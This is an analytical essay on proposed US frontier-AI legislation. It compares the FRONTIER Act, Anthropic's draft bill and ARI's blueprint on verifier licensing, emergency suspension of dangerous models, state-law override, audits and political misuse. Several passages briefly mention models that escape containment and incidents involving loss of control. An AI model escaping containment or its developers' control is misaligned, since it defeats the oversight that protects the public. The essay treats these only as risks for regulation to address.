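ARI would begin with government examiners because it argues that no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet. One team would test models, and another would monitor each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve monitors the largest banks. Private verifiers could join later, but only for the kinds of risk where the government certified that enough qualified verifiers existed. Eventually two private verifiers would examine each risk, one chosen by the company and one by the government, and any marked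 difference between their findings would trigger a review. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pass them on to the verifiers.

This approach addresses the problem found in Gujarat better than the other two proposals, but it depends on the government hiring scarce experts from the start, which the EU's AI Office has found very difficult. ARI suggests using the special pay and hiring rules of a national laboratory, which might help.

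If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, the first full assessment might not arrive until the end of 2028, even if the first suitable verifier got its licence as soon as the licensing rules were ready. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write those rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the day the verifier got its licence, and the verifier would have up to six months to report. A developer that released a major model every 110 days could release six before the report arrived.

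### Is a useful model safe enough?

The FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. This is more demanding than the White House accord's "as intended" test, and a verifier could use it to fail a filter that catches only half of dangerous requests.

It is also very hard to answer. Suppose a model would help medical researchers save 1,000 lives a year, but might help someone start an epidemic that killed 10 million people. If *p* is the chance of such an epidemic each year, the benefit and the risk are equal when

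*p* × 10,000,000 = 1,000, so *p* = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

A verifier who estimated the chance at 1 in 20,000 would pass the model, while one who estimated it at 1 in 5,000 would fail it. No virology test is nearly precise enough to show which estimate is right. Both verifiers could be honest, but the developer would have an obvious reason to hire the first.

The comparison could also let a very useful model pass despite poor safeguards. If the same model saved 100,000 lives a year, it would pass even with a 1 in 200 chance of causing the epidemic, because the expected loss would be 50,000 lives. This would be true even if a cheap filter could remove most of the danger. A better test would be whether the company had taken every precaution worth its cost. The Under Secretary could move towards this when setting the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, but the definition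 itself would need an amendment.

### Who could stop a model, and how fast

If a verifier found that a model already on sale could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act would require the verifier to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. Normally the company would first get a chance to fix the problem and argue its case, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent.

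The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary, or an official the Secretary picked, would also decide the result. No court could step in until the Secretary issued a final order, unless the company claimed that the law was unconstitutional. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

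Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Calvin also thinks a court order against a dangerous model would be harder to get than it is today, because the draft restricts state courts as well.

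Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft "doesn’t include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but wasn't persuaded, and thought the company seemed content with terms that Mowshowitz would reject. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated research.

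ARI proposes something in between. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, up to a fixed limit. This looks like the best of the three proposals. A company would suffer little lasting harm from losing three days of sales, but a model that helps people make pathogens might do a great deal of harm if it stayed available for that time. Forty-five days without court review is much harder to defend, because it is about two-fifths of the usual time between major model releases.

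The Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act would also not cover some dangerous models. The bill uses the same compute threshold as California, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's draft is better on this point because its threshold is ten times lower. ARI would have the regulator adjust the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

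### What would happen to the states' laws

The FRONTIER Act would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. The July version's override has no end date. State attorneys general could still choose to receive developers' reports and sue over violations.

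The override of state law also seems to begin too early. It has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, they might have no legal duty, state or federal, to keep a published safety promise. A court could decide that the clause leaves existing laws in place, since it forbids states to impose "new" obligations, but the sponsors clearly didn't intend that. Congress could fix the problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

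The federal rules would be an improvement in some respects. Developers would have 72 hours to report critical incidents and would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But the bill has no whistleblower section. SB 53's employee protections might survive, because the override covers companies' disclosures, audits and incident reports and doesn't mention employees.

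ARI's proposal would override less state law. A company that met a federal rule would be excused from a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could set stricter rules, and the federal system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Under this proposal, companies might face several sets of rules, which is the main practical argument for overriding state law.

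### Audit bills in the states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the biggest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security.

Two years later, Illinois succeeded in making audits compulsory. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes this requirement as the main difference between Illinois's law and those of California and New York, and notes that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft expanded on the idea. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, it would cancel the first Illinois audits, due in 2028, but large developers would have to start federal audits within a year of its passage.

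Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in June 2025, would also require yearly outside audits. Michigan was not among the three states that had passed frontier safety laws when ARI published its blueprint in August 2026.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. The bill didn't pass that year, though the idea of licensed private verifiers reappeared in the FRONTIER Act.

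Supporters of private verification think that competing organisations can develop better tests faster than a government department can. The government would only have to judge the verifiers, which takes fewer experts than judging every model. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". The argument for competition seems plausible if verifiers compete to find faults, but they may overlook faults to win work if developers choose their own verifiers.

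Unlike SB 813, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits, the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers. If a catastrophe followed a bad assessment, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need "clear and convincing" proof. Without some protection, small audit firms might refuse the work. But ARI argues that "there could be nothing worse" than a thriving market of verifiers with immunity for their own negligence. It proposes a sensible way to get the market started without making the immunity permanent: verifiers would have limited protection while government examiners were checking the same risks, and less as the public came to rely on private verifiers.

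### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

Opponents of compulsory audits worry that large companies can afford them while smaller ones can't. The sponsors reply, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the bill spares smaller firms by covering only those that invest heavily in AI. The arithmetic supports them, since an assessment costing $5 million a year would be only 0.15 percent of the yearly AI spending threshold for the largest tier.

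A better version of the objection is that today's leading developers would shape the rules. The FRONTIER Act requires safety frameworks to draw on "widely-accepted" industry practices, most of which those developers created. A newcomer that builds its models differently might then have to pass tests designed for theirs. ARI responds that the regulator should consult developers but make the final decision itself. The regulator could also accept a different safeguard if the newcomer showed that it worked at least as well.

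The thresholds also leave the same gap as California's law. A company must exceed both the spending and the revenue figures, so a laboratory that sells nothing would not face either kind of audit.

### Would America lose ground to China?

Trump withdrew the first version of the June order amid concern that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Even a 30-day wait takes up more than a quarter of the usual gap between major models, and a Chinese company could release its model at any time while an American rival waited. The FRONTIER Act might formally cover a Chinese developer that offered a large enough model to Americans, but American verifiers are unlikely to get access to its offices.

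Supporters can reply that none of the three proposals makes a company wait for routine permission to release a model. Verifiers would work throughout the year, and only an emergency order or a serious dispute would hold a model back. If a company uses the 30 days before a launch for its own final checks, the government's testing needn't delay the launch.

Audits might protect the American lead, because the licensed verifiers would examine how a company secures its models' weights. A rival that stole the weights would avoid the whole cost of training. Audits would slow companies down a little, but that drawback is probably small compared with the danger.

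### A lever for politicians

The hardest objection to answer is that an administration could use these powers against companies it disliked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers, and would also decide whether to suspend a model. An official could misuse this power without issuing an order, because a private hint might be enough to make a company change how its chatbot answered questions about the president.

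Anthropic may have written its draft with this in mind. Hashim calls it the work of a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That makes the demand for a judge more understandable, but it doesn't justify leaving the evaluators without standards, because their absence would do little to restrain a vindictive official.

The FRONTIER Act contains real safeguards. The Secretary would have to explain each order in writing and send Congress a copy within three days. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts were materially different. The bill would also forbid any federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophe. If ARI is right that the administration already blocks releases without published criteria, that clause would give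 companies some protection, because they could challenge an informal ban in court.

These safeguards work best against formal orders. A company that depends on federal contracts might still give in to an official's telephone call without suing. Congress could make such calls riskier by requiring officials to record every request to delay or change a model, and by giving the Under Secretary a fixed term and protection from dismissal, but the FRONTIER Act does neither.
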